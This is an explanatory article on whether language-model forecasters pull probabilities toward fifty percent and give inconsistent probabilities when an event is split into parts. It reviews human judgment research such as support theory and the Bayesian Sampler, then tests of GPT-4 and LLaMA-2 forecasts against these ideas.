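# Do language model forecasters pull probabilities toward fifty percent and change them when an event is split into parts?

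## What are these two biases, and how do they appear in people?

A probability forecast is an estimate, from 0% to 100%, of how likely an event is. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write such forecasts on almost any subject. From the 1970s onward, psychologists studying human judgment described two errors that these models might share. Compression toward fifty percent means giving probabilities systematically closer to 50% than the evidence or the outcomes warrant. Decomposition sensitivity means giving the same event different probabilities depending on how someone divides it into parts, options or steps.

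An invented example shows both biases. A central bank meets next month, and it changed its interest rate at 10 of 100 past meetings held under similar conditions. A forecaster who knows this record answers five questions, each on a separate day.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will the bank change its rate? | 20% |
| Will the bank leave its rate unchanged? | 80% |
| Will the bank raise its rate? | 8% |
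| Will the bank cut its rate by a quarter point or less? | 14% |
| Will the bank cut its rate by more than a quarter point? | 7% |

The answers for "change" and "unchanged" are 20% and 80%, which add up to 100%, as they should. But based on the record, they should be about 10% and 90%, so both answers are too close to 50%. A change can only be a rise, a small cut or a larger cut, yet the answers for these three add up to 29%, more than the 20% given for "change". This pattern of judging a whole less probable than the sum of its separately judged parts is called subadditivity.

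### Terms and measures

A partition is a set of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, so their probabilities must sum to 100%. "Unchanged", "rise", "small cut" and "larger cut" form a partition, but the forecaster's answers for them sum to 109%. If each outcome had a ticket that paid $1 when it happened, and the tickets were priced at the forecaster's probabilities, buying all four would cost $1.09 and always return $1.

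A set of probabilities is coherent if it follows the rules of probability, whether or not it is accurate. One of those rules, complementarity, requires the probabilities of an event and its negation to sum to one. A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about one in five of the events it puts at 20% come true. A forecaster can have either property without the other. The answers 20% and 80% above are coherent but poorly calibrated. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) notes that a system with good average calibration can still give the same claim a 70% chance of being supported and a 60% chance of being unsupported. Incoherence does affect accuracy, however, and *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) cites a proof that for any incoherent set of probabilities, at least one coherent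 set is closer to the true frequencies.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome coded 0 or 1; lower is better. Over the bank's 100 meetings, a constant forecast of 10% scores 0.09 and a constant forecast of 20% scores 0.10, so doubling the probability worsens the score by only 0.01. For an event that happens once in 100 times, forecasting 2% instead of 1% worsens it by 0.0001. A forecaster can therefore have a respectable Brier score and still be off by a factor of two or more on every rare event. Such errors are easier to see in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), because that scale sets 50% at zero and spreads out small probabilities. The step from 50% to 51% covers 0.04 units, and the step from 1% to 2% covers 0.70.

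A person's probability is the number they report, but a language model has at least two numbers that could count as its probability. A stated probability is the number the model writes in its answer. A token probability is the probability the model's output layer assigns to an answer word such as "yes". The two can differ for the same model and question, so a finding about one may not hold for the other. The stage of training also matters. A base model is trained only to predict text. Preference fine-tuning then trains it on human or model judgments of which answers are better. The best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO).

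### How far people stay too close to fifty percent

The human evidence for compression is not entirely uniform. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, found that people overestimate small frequencies of death and underestimate large ones. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, list estimates for 41 causes of death, scaled to a US population of 205 million. Participants estimated 183 deaths a year from botulism, which killed 2 people, and 23,599 from heart disease, which killed 738,000.

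These estimates were compressed toward the middle of the list of causes, not toward 50%. Even heart disease killed only about 0.36% of the population in a year, so a pull toward 50% would have raised the estimates for both heart disease and botulism. Instead, the participants' estimate for heart disease was about thirty times too low.

On other tasks, people give probabilities that are too extreme. Slovic and his co-authors also describe an experiment in which 66 people picked the more frequent of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. At odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time, and at a million to 1, they were right 90% of the time. A calibrated person who is right 90% of the time would give odds of 9 to 1. The direction of human error therefore depends on the task, so a system trained on human writing won't necessarily inherit a pull toward fifty percent.

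A more specific source of answers near the middle is the phrase "fifty-fifty". In surveys about unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, the distribution of answers has a bump at exactly 50%. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced the bump to open-ended questions, in which respondents supply their own number. It vanished when respondents were given a scale with explicit options. They conclude that some people answer 50% to mean that they have no idea. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, treat these answers as a practical problem for analysts who rely on elicited probabilities, and look for ways to redistribute the excess.

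The bump at 50 can distort averages. Suppose 80 people out of 100 put a risk at 2% and the other 20 answer "50" because they do not know. The mean is 11.6%, almost six times the typical answer, even though none of the 80 moved their answers toward 50. One remedy is to ask a second question. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 respondents to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and to say whether the number was a good estimate or they did not know the chances.

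The form of the question can change a risk estimate much more than this. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which four groups estimated the death rates of the same illnesses, each group using a different question format. People who estimated how many of every 100,000 heart attack patients die gave a typical answer of 13,011, not far from the true 16,250. People who estimated how many patients survive for each one who dies gave answers equivalent to 131 deaths per 100,000, about a hundredth of the first group's figure. For influenza, the two groups' figures were 393 and 26, while the true figure was 1.

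### Support theory

Support theory is the main psychological account of decomposition sensitivity. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler introduced it in *Support Theory* (1994), and Rottenstreich and Tversky revised it in 1997. In this theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so a person may judge "homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger" differently even though both cover the same deaths.

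Every description A has a support s(A), a number for the strength of the evidence that the judge has for it. That evidence may be a statistic, or just the ease with which examples come to mind. When exactly one of A and B must be true, the judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The theory adds an assumption about detail. If A can happen in exactly two ways, A1 and A2, then

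s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2).

The left-hand inequality compares a description that doesn't name the two ways with one that does. The right-hand inequality compares naming both ways together with assessing each separately. Tversky and Koehler had assumed that the two sides of the right-hand inequality were equal. Rottenstreich and Tversky gave examples where they were not, and replaced "equal to" with "at most", as the cognitive scientist Louis Narens recounts in *A Foundation for Support Theory Based on a Non-Boolean Event Space*.

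By these two lines, P(A, not A) has numerator s(A), P(not A, A) has numerator s(not A), and both have denominator s(A) + s(not A). The probabilities of an event and its negation should therefore sum to one whatever the supports are. This property, called complementarity, holds even for a person whose probabilities are far from the truth.

Suppose there are four possible outcomes, A, B, C and D. A person asked separately about A compares it with "not A", which lumps B, C and D together without naming them. By the inequalities, the support for "not A" is at most s(B) + s(C) + s(D). Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, write this support as w times that sum, with w between 0 and 1. If w is 1, the four judgments, one for each outcome, add up to one. If w is smaller, the denominator in each judgment is too small and the total exceeds one. For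 example, if each outcome has a support of 1 and w is 0.5, each gets a probability of 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%, and the total is 160%.

Naming the parts of A within a single question should also raise the judged probability of A, which is called the unpacking effect. The question then uses s(A1 or A2) in place of s(A). This support is at least as large, and a larger numerator raises the ratio. By the same reasoning, naming the parts of the alternative should lower the judged probability of A.

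### What doctors, lawyers and traders did

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested complements and larger partitions using the case of a 67-year-old man admitted to hospital after a heart attack. Half of 149 medical students in Toronto judged the chance that he would survive the hospital stay, and the other half judged the chance that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%. The researchers then split the patient's future into four periods and asked each of 52 physicians in Tel Aviv to judge one of them: death during this admission, death within a year, survival for one to ten years, or survival beyond ten. The averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, a total of 164% (95% confidence interval 134% to 194%).

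Students judged the complements here and physicians judged the partition, so the contrast is not perfectly clean. Narens describes two studies that compared both totals within one profession. In November 1997, Fox and Birke asked 200 practicing attorneys about Paula Jones's sexual harassment case against President Clinton, with each attorney judging a single outcome. The median was 20% for a judicial verdict and 75% for any other outcome, a total of 95%. When "any other outcome" was split into settlement, dismissal, immunity and withdrawal, the medians for all five outcomes summed to 149%. The median for settlement alone was 85%, higher than the 75% for the whole category that includes it. In the other study, professional options traders judged where Microsoft's share price would close, and their totals were about 98% for two price ranges and about 150% for four.

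Each doctor and lawyer answered only one question, so these totals combine different people's answers and don't show that any individual was inconsistent. Koehler and colleagues instead asked each of 115 participants at Stanford to judge the probability of all four possible majors for social science students, given one course the student had taken. Only 7 participants had totals at or below 100%, even though the instructions pointed out that a 35% probability for one major leaves 65% for the others. Totals were larger for courses that seemed typical of every social science, such as statistics, than for courses that seemed typical of none, such as modern physics. Evidence that fit all the majors raised the probability participants gave to each, although a higher probability for one major should leave less for the others.

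Redelmeier and colleagues argue that the effect can't be fully explained by people taking the question as a hint that the outcome it names is likely. Such a hint would also push totals for complements above 100%, but the total for complements in their study was 99%. Their physicians also knew that colleagues were evaluating the other outcomes.

However, complementarity does not always hold. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that people's probabilities for an event and its complement added up to more than one in some cases and less than one in others, and they proposed an extension of support theory to account for this. In the strict unpacking effect, a person gives one probability for the whole event, and it is higher when the question names the event's parts. Support theory writes this as s(A) < s(A1 or A2). Narens judges the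 evidence for this effect much weaker than the evidence that separately judged parts add up to more than the whole.

Listing more possibilities can still change people's decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with fever and headache to 148 medical students. Of those whose description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a head scan, compared with 32% of those whose description also mentioned four more serious conditions.

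### Out of sight in the fault tree

Engineers assess the safety of reactors and other complex systems with fault trees, diagrams that sort possible failures into branches. If people attend mainly to what a description names, the choice of branches should affect their probability estimates. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), using a tree for a car that fails to start.

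The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how 100 starting failures would divide among these branches. Other participants saw a pruned tree, with three of the named branches missing. Failures from the missing branches belonged under "all other problems", so the estimate for that branch should have risen by exactly their share. Slovic and colleagues report the average estimates.

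| Group and missing branches | "Other", full tree | "Other", pruned tree: correct share | "Other", pruned tree: actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students; battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Students who did not see the starting, ignition and mischief branches moved about a sixth of those branches' share to "other" and spread the rest over the branches they could see. The battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. Mechanics with about 15 years of experience moved about two fifths to "other". Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. Experience seems to have helped somewhat, but the groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 members.

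In a follow-up experiment, people who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower overall probability of a starting failure, from any cause, than people who saw the full tree. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that presenting one branch as two separate branches raised its perceived importance, while adding detail to the tree had only small effects.

Researchers disagree about why people underrate "all other problems". People may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust whoever drew the diagram to have included what matters. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set up an experiment to separate such explanations, which they called availability, ambiguity and credibility. They varied how believable the cover story was, and separately recorded which causes people could think of unaided.

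### Four ways to divide an event

Experiments on people and models divide events in four ways, and a result for one way does not apply to the others.

In a *sum over a partition*, the forecaster answers a separate question about each outcome, and the researcher adds up the answers. The heart attack patient and the Jones lawsuit are examples. A total above 100% proves that the answers are incoherent but doesn't show which is wrong.

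*Unpacking within one question* means listing an event's parts in the question but asking for a single probability. A researcher asks "Will the bank change its rate?" and "Will the bank change its rate, whether by a rise, a small cut or a larger cut?", then compares the answers. In support theory, this tests only the left-hand inequality. A forecaster can give the same answer to both wordings even if its probabilities for the separate parts total 150%.

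The *number of options listed* matters when the forecaster sees the whole list and divides 100% among its options, as in the fault-tree study. The probabilities then always add up to 100%, so the error shows only when you compare lists. Redelmeier and colleagues had 59 hospital doctors at Stanford diagnose a young woman with abdominal pain. Gastroenteritis got 31% on a list of three entries and 16% on a list of six. Those figures are close to one third and one sixth, as you would expect from partition dependence, which pulls each option's probability toward one divided by the number of options listed. Ectopic pregnancy, the other diagnosis on both lists, fits less well. Judging by the reported averages, it got about 19% on the short list and 15% on the long one.

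*Multiplication along a chain of steps* applies to an event that requires several things to happen in turn. The forecaster estimates the probability of each step assuming the earlier steps have happened, then multiplies the estimates to get the probability of the event. Compression affects every estimate, so the product is too high when the steps are below 50% and too low when they are above it. If three steps should each get 10%, the product should be 0.1%, but a forecaster who gives each step 20% gets 0.8%, which is eight times too high. If three steps should each get 90%, the product should be 73%, but a forecaster who gives each step 80% gets 51%.

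## Could one pull toward fifty percent produce both biases?

Compression toward fifty percent and subadditivity look like separate faults, but a little arithmetic connects them. Suppose that a forecaster who should give an event the probability p instead answers

p′ = (1 − 2d)p + d,

where d is a number between 0 and 0.5 that stays the same for every question. This formula pulls each answer toward 50%. If d is 0, every answer is right, and if d is 0.5, every answer is 50%. If d is 0.1, an event that should get 10% gets 18%, and an event that should get 90% gets 82%.

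Those two answers still add up to 100%. For any event and its negation, the formula gives (1 − 2d)p + d and (1 − 2d)(1 − p) + d, which sum to 1 − 2d + 2d, or 1. Now take a partition of n outcomes and ask about each one separately. The correct probabilities sum to one, and the formula adds d once for each outcome, so the answers sum to

(1 − 2d) + nd = 1 + (n − 2)d.

With equally likely outcomes and a d of 0.1, the totals grow like this:

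| Number of outcomes | Correct probability of each | Answer for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 36.7% | 110% |
| 4 | 25% | 30% | 120% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 180% |

The outcomes need not be equally likely. If one of four outcomes should get 97% and the others 1% each, the answers are 87.6% for the first and 10.8% for each of the others, which again total 120%.

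Splitting a single event works the same way. The estimate for the whole event includes d once, and the separate estimates for its k exclusive parts include it k times, so the parts total (k − 1)d more than the whole. If d is 0.1, an event that should get 20% gets 26%, but when it is split into four parts, their estimates total 56%.

Since d sets the size of both biases, a measurement of one predicts the other. In the invented central bank example, the forecaster gave 20% to an event that should have received 10%, which requires a d of 0.125. With that d, its probabilities for the three kinds of rate change should have totaled 45%. They totaled 29%, so the formula does not describe that forecaster.

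### Misread memories and small samples

Two theories of human judgment lead to this formula. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2014) proposes one of them, called probability theory plus noise. In this theory, a person estimates a probability by recalling cases and counting those in which the event happened, but has a probability d of misreading whether it happened in any given case.

Misreadings are equally likely in both directions, but they don't cancel out. Suppose someone remembers 100 rate meetings, of which 10 ended in a change, and d is 0.1. On average, this person misses one of the 10 changes and mistakes 9 of the other 90 meetings for changes. They therefore count 18 changes and estimate the probability of a change at 18%.

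Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, derive the same average answer without any misreading. In their theory, a person recalls or imagines N cases and counts the number S in which the event happens. Simply reporting S/N would be rash when N is small, because one success in one try would give 100%. The person therefore combines the count with a prior, an initial belief about which probabilities are plausible. For the symmetric priors that Zhu and colleagues use, this amounts to adding β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures, so the answer is (S + β)/(N + 2β). With β equal to 1, one success in one try gives two thirds. Averaged over many samples, the answer is

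p′ = [N/(N + 2β)]p + β/(N + 2β),

which is the original formula with d = β/(N + 2β). If β is 1, a sample of 8 cases gives a d of 0.1, and a sample of 98 cases gives a d of 0.01.

On this account, compression is a sensible response to having few samples, because hedged estimates are closer to the truth on average, although they are no longer coherent. A larger sample improves both accuracy and coherence. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (Zhu, Newall and colleagues, 2022) uses the theory to explain why participants whose judgments were more coherent were also more accurate. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater do not claim that the hedging is ideal. They describe another prior that is easy to use and would keep average judgments coherent, but people who used it would not make the errors that experiments find.

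The two theories differ on conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost on an icy day. Under probability theory plus noise, a person divides one misread count by another. Under the Bayesian Sampler, a conditional probability gets the same pull toward 50% as any other judgment. Zhu and colleagues asked 59 people about strongly related descriptions of English weather ("icy" and "frosty", "normal" and "typical"). The noise theory predicts that eight combinations of these judgments should average zero. Seven differed from zero in the direction the Bayesian Sampler predicts. In a second experiment, with 84 people and less closely related descriptions, the combinations were mostly close to zero. The Bayesian Sampler fitted most participants' average answers better in both experiments. The noise theory fitted the spread of individual answers in the second experiment better once the researchers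 allowed large samples.

### Sums in which the pull cancels

Both theories make a less obvious prediction about sums of several judgments. For any events A and B, probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

Under the formula, each judgment with a plus sign adds a d and each judgment with a minus sign subtracts one. This sum has two of each, so the d's cancel. What remains is the correct sum multiplied by 1 − 2d, which is still zero. Probability theory also requires that

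P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0,

but here two plus signs face one minus sign, and the compressed answers leave one d over.

For example, suppose event A has a probability of 30%, B has 50%, both together have 10%, and at least one of them has 70%. With a d of 0.1, the forecaster's answers are 34%, 50%, 18% and 66%, so the balanced sum is 34 + 50 − 18 − 66 = 0. The probability of "B and not A" is 40%, but the forecaster answers 42%, so the unbalanced sum is 34 + 42 − 66 = 10 percentage points, which equals d.

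Costello and Watts tested this on people's judgments of Irish weather, on a scale from 0 to 100. In data from 83 people, the balanced sum averaged 0.66. Yet in 49% of cases the same people rated a combination such as "cloudy and cold" more probable than one of its components, which it can't be. In a second experiment with 66 people, four sums with one d left over averaged 25, and two sums with two left over averaged 51, about twice as much, as the theories predict. These averages imply a d of about 0.25, a pull so strong that an event that should get 1% would get 25.5%.

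The balanced sums fit the noise theory less well in the second experiment. The two sums averaged −3.9 and 3.8, so it is partly luck that their combined average was almost exactly zero. A later version of the theory adds extra noise to judgments that contain "and" or "or", which allows balanced sums to differ from zero.

Costello and Watts argue that the bias could not cancel so well unless people's underlying judgments followed probability theory. This seems too strong, because any fixed addition cancels in the same way. Someone who answers 50% to every question also gets 0 on the balanced sums, and gets 50 and 100 on the others. Someone who adds 10 points to every correct probability gets 0, 10 and 20, with no pull toward 50%. But the second person's answers for an event and its negation would total 120%, so we also need complements to total 100% to show that the pull centers on 50%. People's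 answers usually meet this condition. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty* (2000) cites numerous studies in which people's probabilities for two exhaustive events sum to about 100%.

### When the options share a list

When a forecaster divides 100% among listed options, the pull is toward an equal share instead of 50%. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people start by giving every listed event the same probability and then adjust too little. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model such judgments as a linear mixture. With n options and a weight of λ on the equal split, the simplest version is

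p′ = λ(1/n) + (1 − λ)p.

Over the whole list, the first term sums to λ and the second to 1 − λ, so the probabilities always add up to one. With a λ of 0.2, an event that should get 10% gets 18% on a list of two, 12% on a list of five and 10% on a list of ten.

For a yes-or-no question, which has two options, this is the same formula as before, with d equal to λ/2. A forecaster who follows the mixture rule will therefore pull every yes-or-no answer toward 50%, and separate answers about the parts of a larger partition will total more than 100%. The same rule can produce compression, subadditivity or partition dependence, depending on how someone asks the question.

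Even the wording of a question can change the probability people give. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) compared two questions about the same event. The first was how likely it is that Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week, which suggests two possibilities. The second was how likely it is that the hottest day next week will be Sunday, which suggests seven. Answers leaned toward one half for the first question and one seventh for the second. In another of their studies, people judged a job applicant's chances after reading part of a recommendation letter, and the median was 40% with the two-way wording and 23% with the other.

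Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of these studies with 603 Americans. The wording again shifted judgments about the weather, a sports league and the job applicant, but less than in the original. It had no consistent effect on answers to a question about share prices or on a choice between a sure payment and a bet.

Compression can also produce a list effect if a forecaster makes a compressed judgment of each option and then scales the answers to total 100%. With four options and a d of 0.1, an event that should get 10% first gets 18%, and dividing by the total of 1.2 brings it down to 15%. The mixture formula gives the same result with a λ of one third. For n options, λ equals nd/(1 + (n − 2)d), so it rises with the length of the list and, with the same d, reaches 0.56 for ten options. An experiment with lists of different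 lengths could test whether λ rises this way or stays fixed.

The pull can also follow a curve. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (Suleymanov, 2025) models a person's report as a compromise between their beliefs and an equal split. The person raises each probability to a power γ and rescales the results to sum to one. With two options, this multiplies the log-odds by γ. If γ is 0.5, four equally likely outcomes judged in separate yes-or-no questions get about 37% each and total 146%. If the person believes one outcome has a 97% chance and the others 1% each, the total is only 112%. A curved pull therefore also links the two biases, but the total now depends on the probabilities as well as the number of outcomes.

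Suleymanov applied the model to people's judgments about coin flips. Assuming a constant γ fitted the data better overall than assuming no bias, but worse for some partitions. The strength of the pull probably varies with the question, which a theory with a single d can't account for.

### How to tell a pull from support theory

When γ is at most 1, Suleymanov's rule is also a special case of support theory, the one where the support for an event is its probability raised to the power γ. A total above 100% therefore can't show whether a forecaster is hedging or, as support theory proposes, underweighting possibilities that the question doesn't name. The theories differ more in their predictions for other questions.

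| Question format | Support theory | Noise theory and basic Bayesian Sampler | Partition dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation, asked separately | Total of 100% | Total of 100% | Total of 100% |
| Three or more outcomes, asked separately | Total of 100% or more, depending on the evidence | Total of 1 + (n − 2)d | Total of 1 + (n − 2)λ/2, if each question suggests two possibilities |
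| One question that names the event's parts | Answer rises or stays the same | Answer stays the same | Answer depends on how many possibilities the reader counts |

The last row is the strongest test. Under the noise theory, a person counts the same remembered cases whether or not the question names the event's parts, so the answer should not change. Zhu and colleagues accept this, and their own basic model produces no change either. Partition dependence could raise the answer. If a question names three parts of an event, a reader might treat those parts and the event not happening as four equal possibilities, and lean toward three quarters instead of one half.

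In experiments, people tend to judge an event more probable when typical examples of it are named, and less probable when unlikely ones are named. *The samplr package*, which describes software for simulating such judgments, lists this effect among the standard errors in human probability judgment. Support theory's inequality does not allow the decrease. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people start searching their memory from the named example, so a rare example leads them to fewer relevant cases. This memory effect is different from a pull toward 50%, and a forecaster could have both.

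Some human results on separate questions also count against a constant d. A constant d would make the total for four outcomes the same whatever the evidence, but in Koehler and colleagues' study of college majors, the total varied with the evidence.

The heart attack patient raises a different problem. The physicians' total of 164% implies a d of 0.32. The average for each of the four periods should then lie between 32% and 68%, because the formula turns 0% into d and 100% into 1 − d. The actual averages ranged from 14% to 69%. These figures are rough because only about 13 physicians answered each question, but an average of 14% is still hard to reconcile with a minimum of 32%.

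A uniform pull toward fifty percent is therefore unlikely to explain all human subadditivity. Attention to whatever the question names is probably not a complete explanation either, since Fox and Clemen argue that it can't fully account for partition dependence.

### The identities applied to language models

In 2024, Zhu and Griffiths applied the same sums to four language models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA-2. They used 24 pairs of events. Half were about the weather in England on a random day in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold", and half were about political, economic and technological developments by 2025, such as Britain and Greece leaving the European Union.

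For each pair, the models judged A, B, "A and B", "A and not B", "B and not A", and "A or B", for 144 questions in total. The models had to reply with only a number, so the study measured stated probabilities without written reasoning. Zhu and Griffiths varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. They ran each model at temperature 0, where it gives its most likely answer, and at temperature 1, where it draws from the probabilities it has learned. At temperature 1, they asked each question five times to see how much the answers varied.

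All four models showed the human pattern. Deviations from zero were larger when plus signs outnumbered minus signs by more. Within each family, the larger model deviated less, but no model was fully coherent. In the first version of the paper, Zhu and Griffiths also note that average incoherence was slightly higher at higher temperatures.

These results are consistent with a pull toward 50% but don't establish one. The six judgments never include "not A" by itself, so the study can't rule out a model that adds a fixed amount to every answer. It also has no questions that name an event's parts, so it can't distinguish a pull from the explanation support theory offers.

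The variance of the repeated answers was largest for averages near 50% and smallest near 0% and 100%, an inverted U that also appears in people. The Bayesian Sampler predicts this shape, because the variance of its answers is Np(1 − p)/(N + 2β)². Costello and Watts's original model gives the same variance for every event, but it also gives an inverted U if the person misreads a random sample of memories instead of all of them. Some narrowing near the ends is unavoidable in any case, because answers limited to between 0% and 100% can't vary as widely when they average 2% as when they average 50%.

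Zhu and Griffiths nevertheless prefer the Bayesian reading. Under certain assumptions, a model trained to predict the next word can be described as averaging over hidden causes of the text, weighting each by how well it fits the words so far. They treat the event's probability as the hidden cause. The model's answer then resembles the Bayesian Sampler's, a compromise between the evidence in the question and a prior.

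The argument assumes exchangeability, roughly that the order of the observations doesn't matter, though Zhu and Griffiths concede that this may not strictly hold for the pieces of text that a model processes. They also assume that the model truthfully reports the hidden probability. The pull toward 50% requires a prior that is symmetric around 50%, and the derivation doesn't show that a language model has one. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their results do not qualitatively distinguish the Bayesian Sampler from the noise theory, and they didn't ask about conditional probabilities, where the two theories disagree.

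The study also did not test the proposal that the pattern comes from next-word prediction, because it did not compare any model before and after fine-tuning.

This may not fully carry over to later models, because all four models date from 2023 and models now often reason at length before they answer. Larger models did better, which suggests that d is smaller in stronger models. If written reasoning works like drawing more samples, it should lower d further, but that is a conjecture.

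A more direct test would be to ask a newer model separately about an event, its negation, and partitions of different sizes. If the probabilities of the event and its negation total 100%, those of four outcomes 120%, and those of ten outcomes 180%, a single d of 0.1 would explain all three totals. If the event and its negation instead totaled 130% on average, as in the example from *Beyond Calibration*, no value of d could explain that total.

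## Do models' forecasts stay too close to fifty percent?

Outcomes are needed to show whether a model's forecasts are too close to 50%, though contradictions between its answers can be found without them. A forecast near 50% can be appropriate when the forecaster has little information. Someone who knows only that the central bank changed its rate at 10 of 100 past meetings should answer 10% before every meeting, and someone with no reason to favor either outcome should answer 50%. Both will be calibrated, but they lack information such as last week's inflation figures. A compressed forecaster has information that justifies 5% or 95% but still answers 20% or 80%.

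### The slope test

A regression can tell these forecasters apart. It takes a set of forecasts on questions that have since resolved, and fits the line

log-odds that the event happens = a + b × log-odds of the forecast.

For a calibrated forecaster, a is 0 and the slope b is 1. Forecasts are too close to 50% if b is above 1 and too extreme if it is below 1. The constant a measures bias toward Yes or No. If a is negative, events happen less often than the forecasts imply, so the forecaster leans toward Yes.

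Suppose three forecasters answer 200 questions each, and each of them uses only two numbers.

| Forecaster | Higher forecast | Events that happened | Lower forecast | Events that happened | Slope | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | 75% | 90 of 100 | 25% | 10 of 100 | 2 | 0.1125 |
| Poorly informed | 60% | 60 of 100 | 40% | 40 of 100 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Overconfident | 90% | 75 of 100 | 10% | 25 of 100 | 0.5 | 0.21 |

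When the compressed forecaster answers 75%, it gives odds of 3 to 1, but those events happen at odds of 9 to 1. Since 9 is 3 squared, the actual log-odds are twice the forecast log-odds, and the slope is 2. Answering 90% and 10% instead would improve its Brier score to 0.09. The poorly informed forecaster answers even closer to 50% but would gain nothing from bolder answers. Answering 75% and 25% would raise its Brier score from 0.24 to 0.26, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%.

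Slope and lean are hard to separate when most forecasts fall on one side of 50%, as they often do because about 70% of the main questions on the forecasting site Metaculus resolve No. Suppose events forecast at 20% happen 10% of the time. Compression toward 50% (a slope of 1.6 with no lean) would explain this, but so would a lean toward Yes with a slope of 1. Forecasts above 50% can distinguish the two explanations, because events forecast at 80% should happen 90% of the time under compression but 64% of the time under the lean.

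Comparisons of models with human forecasters mostly report Brier scores, spreads and calibration plots instead of this slope, so their evidence on compression is less direct.

### GPT-4 and its contemporaries

People have suspected chatbots of keeping their forecasts too close to fifty percent almost since chatbots first appeared. Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, entered OpenAI's GPT-4 in a three-month Metaculus tournament that began in July 2023. They told it to act as an experienced forecaster and gave it the site's background text, along with the human crowd's median for some questions. It answered 23 yes-or-no questions, such as whether India's Chandrayaan-3 mission would land a rover on the Moon.

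GPT-4's Brier score was 0.20, and the crowd's was 0.07. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, which was not significantly different from GPT-4's score (p = 0.23). With only 23 questions, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

Schoenegger and Park asked whether reinforcement learning from human feedback had pulled GPT-4's forecasts toward 50%. The forecasts varied less than the crowd's, with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points against 29. But the difference in spread around 50% was not significant (p = 0.47), and they concluded that their data did not support this hypothesis. Even a significant difference would not have shown that GPT-4's forecasts were pulled toward 50%, because the crowd knew more. The crowd was on the correct side of 50% for 22 of the 23 questions, and GPT-4 was for 16.

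Their published averages allow a rough version of the slope test. For any set of forecasts,

Brier score = 0.25 + D(1 − 2m),

where D is the mean squared distance of the forecasts from 50%, and m is the factor by which the forecaster should have multiplied those distances to get the best score. Like b, m is above one for forecasts that are too timid, though it makes no allowance for a lean. The reported spreads imply a D of about 0.048 for GPT-4 and 0.095 for the crowd, which gives an m of about 1.0 for GPT-4 and nearly 1.5 for the crowd. On these questions, then, GPT-4 was about as bold as its knowledge justified, and the human crowd was too cautious. Both figures are very imprecise, but they point away from the idea that hedging explains GPT-4's poor score.

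*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models on 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting platforms. Without access to news, the best model, a version of GPT-4, scored 0.208, and most scored around 0.25 or worse. Llama-2-13B scored 0.268 when it wrote out its reasoning. Compression toward 50% can't by itself produce a score above 0.25. By the same formula, such a score means that m is below one half, so Llama-2-13B's forecasts were either much too extreme or leaned the wrong way.

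Halawi and colleagues then built a system that searched for news, summarized the articles, collected several forecasts and combined them with a trimmed mean, an average that drops the most extreme values or gives them less weight. The system scored 0.179, against 0.149 for the human crowd. Where the crowd's probability was between 30% and 70%, which covered about half of the forecasts, the system scored about the same as the crowd (0.238 against 0.240). Its whole deficit therefore came from questions on which the crowd was confident, where these figures suggest scores of roughly 0.12 for the system and 0.05 for the crowd.

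This pattern could come from a system that avoids extreme values or from one that missed the news that had made the crowd confident. The method of combining forecasts may also contribute, because an average of several forecasts is less extreme than the most extreme one.

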